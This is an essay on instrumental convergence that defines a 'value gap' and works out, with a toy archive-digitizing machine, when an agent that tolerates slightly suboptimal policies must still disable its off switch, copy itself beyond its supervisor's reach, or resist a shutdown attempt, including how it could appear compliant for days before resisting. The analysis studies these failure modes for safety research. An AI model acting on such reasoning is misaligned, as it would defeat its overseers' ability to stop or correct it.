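# The value gap that decides whether a near-maximizer resists shutdown or acquires resources

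## Maximizers, near-maximizers and instrumental actions

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to take some of the same steps to achieve them, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. It matters in AI safety because it suggests that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. Most arguments for it make the demanding assumption that the agent always picks its best option.

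A machine has to digitize an archive by Friday, and a supervisor can stop it at any moment with an off switch. If the machine leaves the switch alone, the supervisor might stop it or the hardware might fail, so it finishes the job with probability 0.97. If it disables the switch before it starts, only a hardware fault can stop it, and the probability rises to 0.99. A machine that always picks the best option therefore disables the switch. Would a machine that accepts almost the best option also have to disable it?

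That depends on how much "almost" covers, and on what exactly the machine comes close to.

### Utility, policy and value

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better serve the agent's goals. For the archive machine, let a finished archive have utility 1 and an unfinished one utility 0. Nothing else affects its utility, including the supervisor's wishes. When the outcome is uncertain, expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Since the only possible utilities here are 1 and 0, the machine's expected utility equals its chance of finishing.

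A policy is a complete rule of conduct. For every situation the agent might meet, it specifies an action, or the odds with which the agent picks among several. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the word "strategy" for the same thing. The value of a policy is the expected utility that an agent obtains by following it. If $\pi$ is a policy, $u(o)$ the utility of an outcome $o$, and $P(o\mid\pi)$ the probability of that outcome under the policy, then the value of the policy and the best attainable value are

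$$V(\pi)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid\pi)\,u(o),\qquad V^*=\max_{\pi}V(\pi).$$

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that collect reward at every step instead of a single payoff at the end. It defines value as the sum of expected rewards, with less weight on later ones. The best attainable value is again the maximum over all policies.

A maximizer follows a policy whose value equals $V^*$. A near-maximizer follows a policy whose value lies within a stated distance of it:

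$$V(\pi)\ge V^*-\varepsilon.$$

The agent's slack $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall from the best attainable value $V^*$ that it tolerates. For the archive machine, $V^*$ is 0.99. With a slack of 0.05, any policy worth at least 0.94 is acceptable, so the machine can leave the switch alone, which is worth 0.97. With a slack of 0.01, a policy must be worth at least 0.98, so leaving the switch alone is no longer acceptable. Disabling the switch is worth 0.99, so the machine can do that whatever its slack.

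Disabling the switch is an instrumental action, meaning one an agent takes for what it makes possible later. The machine's utility function doesn't include the state of the switch, so the whole gain of 0.02 comes from the uninterrupted work that follows. Buying a second scanner, or taking one from the office next door, would be instrumental in the same way.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

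The off-switch case comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took care to prevent it. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the reasoning. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no chess, so it has very low utility, and a robot that maximizes expected utility therefore acquires the subgoal of preventing it. Money buys chess books and tutors, so the robot also has a reason to rob banks.

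Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and its standard wording. According to the thesis, several things would make an agent more likely to achieve almost any goal in most situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. An agent that places no value on its own survival can still have a reason to survive, because it can usually do more for a future goal if it is around to work on it. Bostrom was wary of calling such reasons "drives", because most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

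Bostrom's sentence makes two claims and presents the second as following from the first. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates them. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, including power, would help with most goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. It does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

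Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier made a similar distinction about Omohundro's argument in *AI prediction case study 5*. They thought it nearly certain that a generic AI *could* end up with these drives, but that the claim that it very likely *would* needed extra assumptions.

Thorstad's bank case and the archive machine both involve an agent that might pass up something useful, but for different reasons. Thorstad declines to rob the bank because he has other goals. When his utility function includes those goals, robbery probably isn't his best option, and even a perfect maximizer with his values wouldn't do it. The archive machine has no other goals, and disabling the switch is its best option with everything it cares about already counted. If it leaves the switch alone, that is only because the advantage of disabling it was too small to guarantee that the machine would do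 so. The rest of the argument here concerns cases like the machine's, where Goal Realization holds but Goal Pursuit may still fail because the advantage is too small.

### The order of advantages and their size

Most arguments get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. As Tarsney states this assumption, the agent always follows a strategy with at least as great an expected utility as any other available. Such an agent's choice depends only on how the strategies rank, so it would disable the switch even if that raised the chance of success only from 0.97 to 0.970001. It would be free to do either only if the two options were exactly tied.

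The argument doesn't depend on high stakes. The chess robot example obscures this a little, because unplugging the robot for good ends all its chess, which makes resisting look enormously valuable. A robot that stood to lose one game in a million would have the same reason to resist, provided that resisting had no downside.

A better example is Bostrom's maximizer whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each round of tests adds less than the one before, but as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. Bostrom argues likewise that if self-reproducing probes made it possible to settle space with few resources, expansion could be worthwhile even for gains that were "somewhat marginal".

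The sizes of gains and losses matter to a maximizer only because they determine how it ranks its options. Tarsney considers an agent that can gain power only by risking a bad outcome, and finds cases in which any maximizer with real preferences accepts the risk if it is small enough. Suppose that tampering with the switch wrecks the archive machine with probability $p$. Tampering is then worth $0.99(1-p)$, which exceeds 0.97 as long as $p$ is below about 0.02. At $p=0.019$ the advantage is only about 0.001, but the maximizer still tampers.

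The formal versions of the thesis work the same way. Tarsney proves that if one branch of a decision gives an agent every prospect that the other branch does, plus all slight variations on those prospects, then practically any maximizer takes the branch with more options. The proof starts with the best prospect on the narrower branch and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The resulting prospect is available on the wider branch and has a higher expected utility, however small the amount of probability moved. In the archive case, disabling the switch moves a probability of exactly 0.02 from "unfinished" to "finished".

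Turner and colleagues instead prove a result about how many goals favor an action. They represent a goal by the rewards it attaches to the states of an environment, shuffle those rewards among the states, and count the shuffles under which a given action is optimal. Shutdown is typically a single state that the agent can't leave, while an agent that stays on could settle in many other states, so most shuffles put the best reward somewhere other than shutdown.

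A miniature version shows what the count leaves out. Let an agent end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and let only the reward of that final state matter. Three different rewards can go to the three states in six ways, and in four of the six the highest reward lies outside shutdown. This holds for any three different rewards, but the cost of accepting shutdown does not stay the same:

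| Rewards | Arrangements in which a maximizer avoids shutdown | Arrangements in which an agent with slack 0.05 cannot accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

When the rewards are spread out, giving up the best state reduces value by at least 0.5, which is more than a slack of 0.05 allows. Shutdown reduces value by at most 0.02 when the rewards are bunched together, so the near-maximizer can always accept it. The maximizer behaves the same way in both rows. A theorem about how often avoiding shutdown is optimal can therefore be correct without determining what an agent with some slack must do.

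### Why study agents that fall short

One reason is that finding the best policy is usually too hard. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that Omohundro himself conceded that real agents can only be approximately rational, because calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation. Turner and colleagues likewise write that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems apply only to optimal ones. They expect their key conclusions to generalize, but leave suboptimal policies to future work. They may well be right about agents with a lot to lose from shutdown, but the bunched rewards in the table suggest that the conclusions can't hold for every agent.

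The other reason concerns why people model agents as maximizers. The usual justification is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that violates these conditions by preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The agent drives in circles, wasting its time and energy.

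Suppose that such an agent will pay up to a dollar for each move. No utility function matches its preferences exactly, but one that ranks the three cities equally and counts only dollars comes close. Under that function, the best choice is to stay put, and each move falls short of it by at most a dollar, so the agent is a near-maximizer with a slack of one dollar per choice. The losses add up if the agent keeps circling, so it matters whether the slack applies to each choice or to the whole policy. This example doesn't prove a general theorem, but it shows how choices that are only roughly coherent can fit expected utility theory only roughly.

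Omohundro thinks that a capable agent would face steady pressure to become more rational. Competitors exploit irrational behavior, and a system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove every weakness it finds, so a sufficiently powerful system should end up close to optimal for its level of resources. Bostrom is less sure that this pressure affects every agent. An agent with incoherent beliefs doesn't stand to lose much if it seldom meets a clever bookmaker, and it may save itself some effort. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh use people as an example, since people fall for extended warranties but don't usually keep losing money to the same trick. They write that a maximizer would find such small losses intolerable, but that an agent that isn't yet a maximizer has no reason to see them that way.

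Omohundro claims that the system will remove its irrationalities only if doing so is "not too expensive in terms of resources". This seems to allow some slack to remain where the last improvements would take more resources than they are worth, but that slack could be small. If the archive machine improved until its slack fell from 0.05 to 0.01, a policy of leaving the switch alone would no longer be good enough, even though its goal, the switch and the supervisor had not changed.

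## The value gap and when it forces an agent to resist

The value gap is what the archive machine would lose by leaving the switch alone. The machine has to disable the switch only if its slack is small enough, and how small depends on the value gap.

### The best an agent can do without the action

A compliant policy is one that never takes the instrumental action in question. For the archive machine, that covers every policy under which it never disables the switch, whatever else it does. If $C$ is the set of compliant policies, the value gap $\Delta$ is the best attainable value minus the best value attainable by a compliant policy:

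$$\Delta = V^*-\max_{\pi\in C}V(\pi).$$

The best attainable value for the archive machine is 0.99 and the best compliant policy is worth 0.97, so the gap is 0.02. A gap can't be negative, because $V^*$ is the maximum over all policies, including the compliant ones. It is zero whenever some compliant policy is optimal, for instance because disabling the switch would achieve nothing.

The value gap is measured against the best compliant policy, which may be quite different from the agent's favorite policy with one step deleted. Suppose the machine could ask the supervisor to wait until Friday, and asking raises its chance of finishing with the switch intact from 0.97 to 0.985. If disabling the switch is still worth 0.99, the gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.005, although the goal and the switch haven't changed. An agent with good compliant alternatives has a small gap even if the noncompliant action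 is very useful.

The definition combines existing ideas. Tarsney represents a decision as a tree and values each branch by the highest expected utility available anywhere along it. Removing every branch that starts with the instrumental action leaves a smaller tree, and $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the two trees. Turner and colleagues sort policies by whether they take a given action in a given state, but don't measure how much the action is worth.

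### The threshold

A near-maximizer accepts any policy worth at least $V^*-\varepsilon$. Whether it can accept a compliant one depends on how $\Delta$ compares with $\varepsilon$.

The best compliant policy is worth $V^*-\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, this is less than $V^*-\varepsilon$, the least the agent will accept, so every policy it accepts takes the action at least sometimes.

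If $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the best compliant policy is worth at least $V^*-\varepsilon$, so the agent has an acceptable policy that never takes the action.

The proof uses only the definitions. It works for any utility function and any number of steps, as long as a best policy and a best compliant policy exist, as they always do in a finite decision tree. A maximizer has zero slack, so any positive gap forces it to act. The usual argument for instrumental convergence is this special case, $\varepsilon=0$.

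When the gap is within the slack, the agent is free to comply, but the gap doesn't determine whether it will.

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, applied the same kind of freedom to software that would offer a doctor several treatments instead of one, while guaranteeing that the expected result stays close to the best whichever treatment the doctor picks. In a randomly generated problem with five states and four actions, a slack of a few percent left several acceptable actions in each state because the actions had similar values. They expect the same of many medical decisions, where treatments often differ only slightly. An agent facing shutdown may have much more at stake, so their result doesn't show that its value gap would be small.

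### How often a forced agent must act

An agent doesn't necessarily take a forced action every time. The archive machine could flip a coin, disable the switch on heads and leave it alone on tails. That policy is worth $0.5\times 0.99+0.5\times 0.97=0.98$, which is the lowest value that a slack of 0.01 allows.

Suppose more generally that the agent is certain to face the choice exactly once, and that it takes the action with probability $p$. If it acts, it can expect at most $V^*$. If it doesn't, it can do no better than the best compliant policy, which is worth $V^*-\Delta$. Therefore

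$$V(\pi)\le pV^*+(1-p)(V^*-\Delta)=V^*-(1-p)\Delta.$$

To stay within its slack, the agent needs $(1-p)\Delta\le\varepsilon$. When $\Delta$ is positive, this gives

$$p\ge 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

No higher bound is possible. An agent that follows a best policy with probability $p$ and a best compliant policy the rest of the time reaches the limit exactly. For the archive machine, with a gap of 0.02, the bound gives these figures:

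| Slack $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon/\Delta$ | Lowest acceptable probability of disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the ratio of slack to gap matters, so the two have to be in the same units. A machine with a slack of 0.01 would have to disable the switch with probability at least 0.95 if the gap were 0.2 instead of 0.02.

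The rise in the table is gradual only because the agent can randomize. Tarsney allows this, but Turner and colleagues work with policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Such an agent has to choose between $p=0$ and $p=1$. With a slack of 0.02 it could leave the switch alone, but with 0.019 it would have to disable it for certain.

### Repeated choices and chance events

The bound assumes a single choice that the agent is sure to face. In practice, the agent may not face it, since most shutdown switches go untouched in a given week and supervisors don't always try to use them.

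Suppose the job lasts five days and the machine can disable the switch on any morning. Suppose also that each day with a working switch lowers the value it achieves by 0.004, and that these losses add up to the same gap of 0.02. With a slack of 0.01, the machine could flip a coin on Monday to decide whether to disable the switch, then stick with the result all week. It could also choose at random each morning, disabling the switch with a probability of about 0.22. It would then be about 72% likely to have disabled the switch by Friday morning. The bound of 0.5 therefore applies to the chance that it *ever* disables the switch, and the chance on a particular morning can be much lower.

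The machine could also leave the switch alone on Monday and Tuesday, losing 0.008 in value, and then disable it with certainty on Wednesday. That loss is also within the slack. A supervisor who saw the machine comply for two days would therefore learn little about what it would do on the third.

If the slack applies to each morning's action separately, the machine can put off disabling the switch all week. Suppose the slack is 0.005. The machine loses only 0.004 by leaving the switch alone today and disabling it tomorrow, so it can accept the delay, and the same reasoning applies every morning. By the end of the week it has lost 0.02, even though each choice was acceptable. If the slack of 0.005 applied to the whole policy instead, the machine would have to disable the switch at some point with probability at least 0.75.

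Chance events cause a different problem. Suppose the supervisor announces a review in one job out of ten, and leaving the switch alone during a review lowers the machine's value by 0.2. In the other nine jobs, nobody goes near the switch. The gap over all jobs is $0.1\times 0.2=0.02$, the same as before, but even a maximizer needs to disable the switch only during reviews. A machine with a slack of 0.01 must disable it in at least half of the reviews, or 5% of all jobs. Reading the bound as half of all jobs would overestimate the minimum by a factor of ten.

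A known result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, covers all these cases. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used it to work out how far a learned policy falls short of an optimal one. Let $g(s,a)$ be the value that an agent loses by taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if it makes the best possible choices from then on. With the best policy as the standard of comparison, the lemma becomes

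$$V^*-V(\pi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[g(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of reward once for each step into the future. For a job with a deadline, like the archive, it can be 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over what happens when the agent follows policy $\pi$. A policy's shortfall is the sum of the losses from its individual choices, each weighted by how likely the agent is to incur it and how far in the future it lies.

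The lemma follows from adding up one equation per step. At each step, the reward plus the best value available afterwards equals the best value available beforehand, minus the loss from the choice. In the sum, every best value cancels except the one at the start. Kakade and Langford scale all values by $1-\gamma$, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma without that scaling. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) has a version for tasks with a fixed number of stages.

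In the review example, the machine faces a review with probability 0.1 and loses 0.2 each time it leaves the switch alone. If it disables the switch in a fraction $q$ of reviews, its shortfall is $0.1\times 0.2\times(1-q)$. To keep the shortfall within a slack of 0.01, $q$ must be at least 0.5.

The lemma also shows that if no single choice loses more than $\delta$ and the task never ends, the whole policy can lose as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per choice allows a total loss of 1.

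### Actions that can replace one another

So far the machine has had only one way to avoid being stopped. Suppose it can also copy itself to a computer that the supervisor doesn't control, and that the copy finishes the job with probability 0.99 even if someone turns the original off.

A policy that never disables the switch can now use the copy and be worth 0.99, so the gap for disabling the switch is zero. The gap for copying is also zero, because the machine could disable the switch instead. Even a maximizer can therefore skip either action, as long as it takes the other. Checking the actions one at a time would miss that condition. A policy that does neither is worth at most 0.97, so the gap for the class "avoid shutdown somehow" is 0.02. With a slack of 0.005, the machine has to do one or the other with probability at least 0.75, but the theory can't predict which.

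The gap is therefore more useful for predicting classes of action than single actions. Adding actions to a class can raise its gap but never lower it, because a policy that avoids the larger class also avoids the smaller one. The gap for a class can also exceed the sum of its members' gaps, as it does here, where the two separate gaps sum to zero.

If engineers lock the switch in a cabinet, the best attainable value stays at 0.99 because the machine can still copy itself. But copying now has no substitute, so its gap rises from zero to 0.02, and the pressure shifts to copying. If the engineers also prevented copying, the best attainable value would fall to 0.97 and a compliant policy would be optimal.

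Turner and colleagues warn that one of their main theorems, which concerns where optimal agents tend to end up, doesn't determine which actions the agents take to get there. They also define two actions as equivalent when both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Disabling the switch and making a copy aren't equivalent by this definition, since only copying leaves a second machine running. They can still replace each other because they are worth the same to this agent.

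Someone has to decide what belongs in the class before calculating its gap. The machine that asked its supervisor to wait until Friday had a gap of 0.005 for disabling the switch. If asking also counts as a way of avoiding shutdown, a compliant machine can't ask, and the gap for the class is 0.02. With a slack of 0.01, the theory predicts that the machine must try to avoid shutdown only if asking counts. Most people would exclude polite requests from a class meant to capture resistance, but it is less clear whether to include a misleading request or one repeated every five minutes.

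Actions can also use up the same slack without being substitutes. Suppose the machine has two switches, and leaving either one alone lowers the value it achieves by 0.008. A slack of 0.01 lets it leave either one alone, but leaving both alone would lower the value by 0.016. The machine doesn't have to disable either particular switch, but it has to disable at least one with probability at least 0.375. Milani Fard and Pineau found the same pattern in their decision aids. In their example, two sets of recommendations are each within the slack but exceed it when combined, because each new option in one state uses up some of the slack available for options in other states.

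### Slack at the start and slack at the moment of choice

Suppose now that the supervisor tries to shut the machine down in only one job out of a hundred. If the machine submits, the chance that the job gets finished falls by 0.6, but not to zero, because a colleague might complete it by hand. In the other ninety-nine jobs, the switch makes no difference.

From the start of the job, the gap is $0.01\times 0.6=0.006$. A slack of 0.01 covers that, so the machine can follow a policy of always submitting. Once the supervisor is reaching for the switch, however, the attempt is no longer a remote possibility and the gap is 0.6. A machine that applies the same slack at that moment has to resist with probability at least

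$$1-\frac{0.01}{0.6}\approx 0.983.$$

The machine has the same goal and the same tolerance in both cases, but in one it can always submit and in the other it almost never can. The difference shrinks as attempts become more common:

| Probability of an attempt | Gap from the start | Lowest acceptable probability of resisting an attempt, slack of 0.01 at the start | Same slack at the moment of choice |
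|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.983 |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.167 | 0.983 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.667 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

With slack at the start, the machine can always submit to shutdown as long as attempts come in fewer than about 1 job in 60. Rare shutdown attempts aren't necessarily safe, though, because the same arithmetic also allows other behavior during them. Kakade and Langford, who were worried about learning algorithms that fail to correct mistakes in states they seldom visit, point out that performance measured from the start is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". By the same reasoning, if shutdown attempts come in 1 job in 100, a machine with slack at the start could do almost anything during one, including something that helps neither its supervisor nor its goal.

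For a maximizer, it doesn't matter when the slack is measured. A policy that is best from the start is also best in every situation it has some chance of reaching, because otherwise the agent could improve the whole policy by changing what it does in that situation. The two versions differ only for agents with some slack, which may be why arguments about maximizers don't need to distinguish them.

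Both versions exist in published work. Research on planning algorithms usually defines a nearly optimal policy in the more demanding way. For instance, *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) requires an ε-optimal policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value from every state, however unlikely the agent is to reach it. A machine that always submits would fail this test.

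Game theorists distinguish between measuring a player's loss in advance and measuring it at the moment of choice. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, require each player's actions to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best response after every possible history of the game, measured when the player might deviate. They show that this is stronger than an earlier condition from the economist Roy Radner, which measures the loss in advance. Myerson and Reny, in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*, also measure the loss at the moment of choice, given the player's signal, but make an exception for a set of very unlikely signals. If that exception covered the one-in-a-hundred shutdown attempt, the machine could submit to shutdown and still meet their condition.

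Which version fits a particular machine depends on how it makes decisions. A machine that chooses a complete policy at the start and then carries it out has slack when it makes that choice. Tarsney's maximizers consider only what lies ahead, not their own past choices. A near-maximizer that did the same, with a fresh slack of 0.01 for each choice, could sincerely plan on Monday to submit to any shutdown attempt that week. If the attempt came on Thursday, it would compare its options again, find that submitting was now 0.6 worse than resisting, and almost certainly resist.

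## How slack is measured and where it comes from

So far every slack has been a number like 0.01, on a scale where a finished archive is worth 1 and an unfinished one 0. That scale is arbitrary under expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, an agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to a "positive affine transformation". You can multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, and the new function describes the same preferences. The ratio between two differences in utility stays the same. In the ice cream example from the LessWrong entry *utility function*, the step from vanilla to chocolate might be 60% of the size of the step from no ice cream to vanilla, and it would be 60% on every scale.

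If the archive machine's utilities are multiplied by 100, its slack must be too. On the old scale, the gap between disabling the switch and leaving it alone was 0.02, so a machine with a slack of 0.05 could leave it alone. On the new scale, disabling the switch is worth 99 and leaving it alone is worth 97, so the gap is 2. The correct slack is now 5, which is 2.5 times the gap, as before. If someone forgets to rescale the slack, 0.05 is only a fortieth of the gap, and the machine seems to have to disable the switch with probability at least 0.975.

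An absolute slack therefore has no meaning until two outcomes set the unit. If those outcomes are the finished and unfinished archive, a slack of 0.01 means that the machine tolerates a chance of finishing one percentage point below the best it could get. This tolerance is a property of the machine and doesn't depend on the scale used.

### Slack as a share

Slack set as a percentage of the best value still depends on where the utility scale puts zero. Suppose the machine accepts anything within 1% of the best value. Multiplying both utilities by 100 doesn't change what it may do, because the slack grows along with the gap. But adding 9 to both, so that a finished archive is worth 10 and an unfinished one 9, raises the slack from 0.0099 to 0.0999 while the gap stays at 0.02. The machine then never has to disable the switch, whereas on the original scale it had to about half the time. A tolerance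 of 10% on the new scale would even let it skip the job altogether.

Computer scientists had the same problem when they graded algorithms that find good but imperfect solutions. *Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) discusses the task of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The leftover points have no links between them, so making the first set as small as possible also makes the leftover set as large as possible. In a network of 100 points where the smallest possible set has 90, an algorithm might find one with 95. That set is about 6% too large, but the same solution leaves over 5 points where it could have left 10, so its leftover set is 50% too small.

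They also report a proof that no measure built only from the value achieved and the best value can stay the same under such changes of scale. For example, multiplying 0.99 and 0.97 by 50 and then subtracting 48.5 turns them into 1 and 0. The right multiplier and constant can turn any best value and any lower value into any other such pair, so a measure unaffected by scale would have to be the same for every shortfall.

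Adding a third value, such as the worst attainable one, fixes this by making slack a share of the range from worst to best. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) gives this definition alongside the share of the best value and notes that the optimization literature uses it widely. In the network, the worst set contains all 100 points, so the algorithm has covered half the distance from worst to best whichever way one describes the task. Ausiello and Paschos mention another version in which the analyst picks a reference value below anything attainable. The third value can also be the value of doing nothing, which makes slack a share of the improvement over doing nothing.

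All of these shares have the same form:

$$\varepsilon=k\,(V^*-r).$$

Here $k$ is the share that the agent tolerates and $r$ is a reference point, which can be the zero of the scale, the worst attainable value or the value of doing nothing. Adding a constant to every utility shifts $V^*$, the worst value and the value of doing nothing by the same amount, but zero stays fixed, so slack measured as a share of the best value changes with the constant.

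The choice of reference point can decide whether the machine has to resist. Suppose a colleague would finish the archive with probability 0.9 if the machine did nothing, and the machine could also wreck the originals, which would reduce the chance to 0. Everything else is as before, and the machine tolerates a shortfall of 10%.

| Slack as 10% of | Slack | Gap | Lowest acceptable probability of disabling the switch |
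|---|---|---|---|
| the range from worst to best | 0.1 × (0.99 − 0) = 0.099 | 0.02 | 0 |
| the improvement over doing nothing | 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.9) = 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

A 0.97 chance of success is nearly as good as 0.99 when both are compared with the worst case. But the colleague would have had a 0.90 chance without the machine, so the machine can add at most 0.09. With the switch intact, it adds only 0.07, about 78% of that maximum.

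Neither reference point is obviously right. The range depends on options that the agent would never take. If the machine could also burn down the building, at a utility of −9, the range and the slack would both grow tenfold, and that added option alone might free the machine to comply. The worst value can also be hard to find. Ausiello and Paschos point out that when the problem is to find the shortest round trip, the worst solution is the longest round trip, which is just as hard to compute. Doing nothing is usually easier to evaluate and closer to what people care about when they ask how much a machine achieved. But someone has to define "nothing", because a machine that stands idle may get a different result from one that turns itself off.

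### An amount for each decision

Slack can also be an allowance for each decision, and the losses then add up. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, use one in a route planner for a car that can drive itself on some roads. The driver wants a fast trip but would accept a slightly slower one with less manual driving. To keep the total loss within $\delta$, the planner allows each action to lose at most

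$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is the earlier limit on accumulated losses, solved for the loss per action.

With a total of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, each action may lose 0.0005. If an agent has a single opportunity to disable its switch, and passing it up would lose 0.02, that loss fits within the total slack but exceeds the allowance per action. The planner rules out any action that exceeds its allowance, so the agent has to disable the switch. Passing up the opportunity would have left most of the total slack, and the agent may never incur another loss, but the rule sets the allowance as if every action will incur one.

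Tercan and Prabhu (2024) write in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that allowances small enough to give this guarantee are generally too tight to leave room for users' preferences. Larger allowances can be too loose, as with the machine that put off disabling its switch every morning until the week was over. Setting slack per decision can therefore force an action that the same total slack would not, or allow a loss that the total would rule out.

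### Thresholds, limited computation and mistakes

How slack changes when more is at stake depends on why the agent falls short. It may be built to accept less than the best. A satisficer, for example, accepts any option whose expected utility passes a threshold. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon's first reply is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next.

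Slack comes from accepting a high enough chance of a satisfactory outcome, even when that chance could be higher. Sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory doesn't create slack by itself. The archive machine already has only those two outcomes, and as a maximizer it would still disable the switch for the tiniest increase in the chance of the satisfactory one.

A satisficer's slack is the difference between the best attainable value and the satisficer's threshold, so it changes whenever the best value does. Tercan and Prabhu compare a traveler who needs to arrive within 30 minutes with one who will accept a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest. If a faster road opens, only the second traveler has to travel faster.

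Whether a satisficer can comply depends only on whether its best compliant policy passes its threshold. Suppose the archive machine's threshold is 0.95. Disabling the switch is worth 0.99 and leaving it alone is worth 0.97, so the slack is 0.04 and the gap is 0.02. If a new trick makes disabling the switch worth 1, the gap grows to 0.03, but the slack grows to 0.05, and leaving the switch alone still passes the threshold. A machine with a fixed slack of 0.025 could comply before the trick but would have to resist after it.

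The machine loses this protection when its options get worse. If aging hardware lowers both values by 0.03, disabling the switch is worth 0.96 and leaving it alone 0.94. The gap hasn't changed, but the slack is down to 0.01, so the machine has to disable the switch at least half the time to reach the 0.95 threshold. If even the best value fell below 0.95, no policy would reach it. The agents that Tercan and Prabhu study still prefer higher values to lower ones below the threshold, so such a machine would disable the switch, as a maximizer does.

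Limited computation produces slack that nobody chose. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ variations. When he searched only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried. A player who searches like this may miss the best move without knowing it. Simon therefore distinguishes the options an agent has from those it considers. As long as a machine doesn't consider disabling its switch, it will leave the switch alone, however large the gap is.

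How long an agent searches may depend on how much it could gain. Simon notes that when information takes resources to gather, how much to gather becomes part of the decision. A toy model shows how this could affect slack. Suppose the archive machine starts with a plan that might fall short of the best by as much as 1. Each hour of planning halves the possible shortfall but uses resources worth 0.02. The machine keeps planning as long as the next hour would reduce the possible shortfall by more than 0.02, so it stops after five hours, with a possible shortfall of about 0.031. That is more than the value gap of 0.02, so the machine might leave the switch alone.

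If the archive becomes a hundred times as important while the value lost per hour of planning stays the same, the gap is 2. The machine plans for twelve hours and stops with a possible shortfall of about 0.024, so it has to disable the switch with probability at least 0.988. Unlike the earlier change of units, this is a real change because the archive has become more valuable relative to planning time. A machine that always planned for five hours would have a possible shortfall of about 3.1 on the important job and could still comply.

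The halving is only an assumption, and some problems stay hard however long an agent works on them. But where extra planning does help, an agent that weighs the benefit of planning against the computation it uses will have the least slack, relative to the gap, where the gap is large. That makes limited computation a poor safeguard, because the agent might accept a shutdown that hardly matters to it but resist one that would make it lose nearly everything it values.

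Designers can also make the slack they choose depend on the situation. Wray and colleagues' planner allows some slack on travel time when the driver is alert, but when the driver is tired it prioritizes self-driving roads and allows no slack. In principle, a designer could give a machine more slack, rather than less, when its supervisor tries to switch it off.

Slack also comes from errors in estimating value. Suppose the archive machine picks whichever option it rates highest, and each rating is off by at most 0.015. It could underrate disabling the switch at 0.975 and overrate leaving it alone at 0.985, so it would leave the switch alone. The two errors add up, so the option it picks can be up to 0.03 worse than the best. In general, the slack is twice the largest error.

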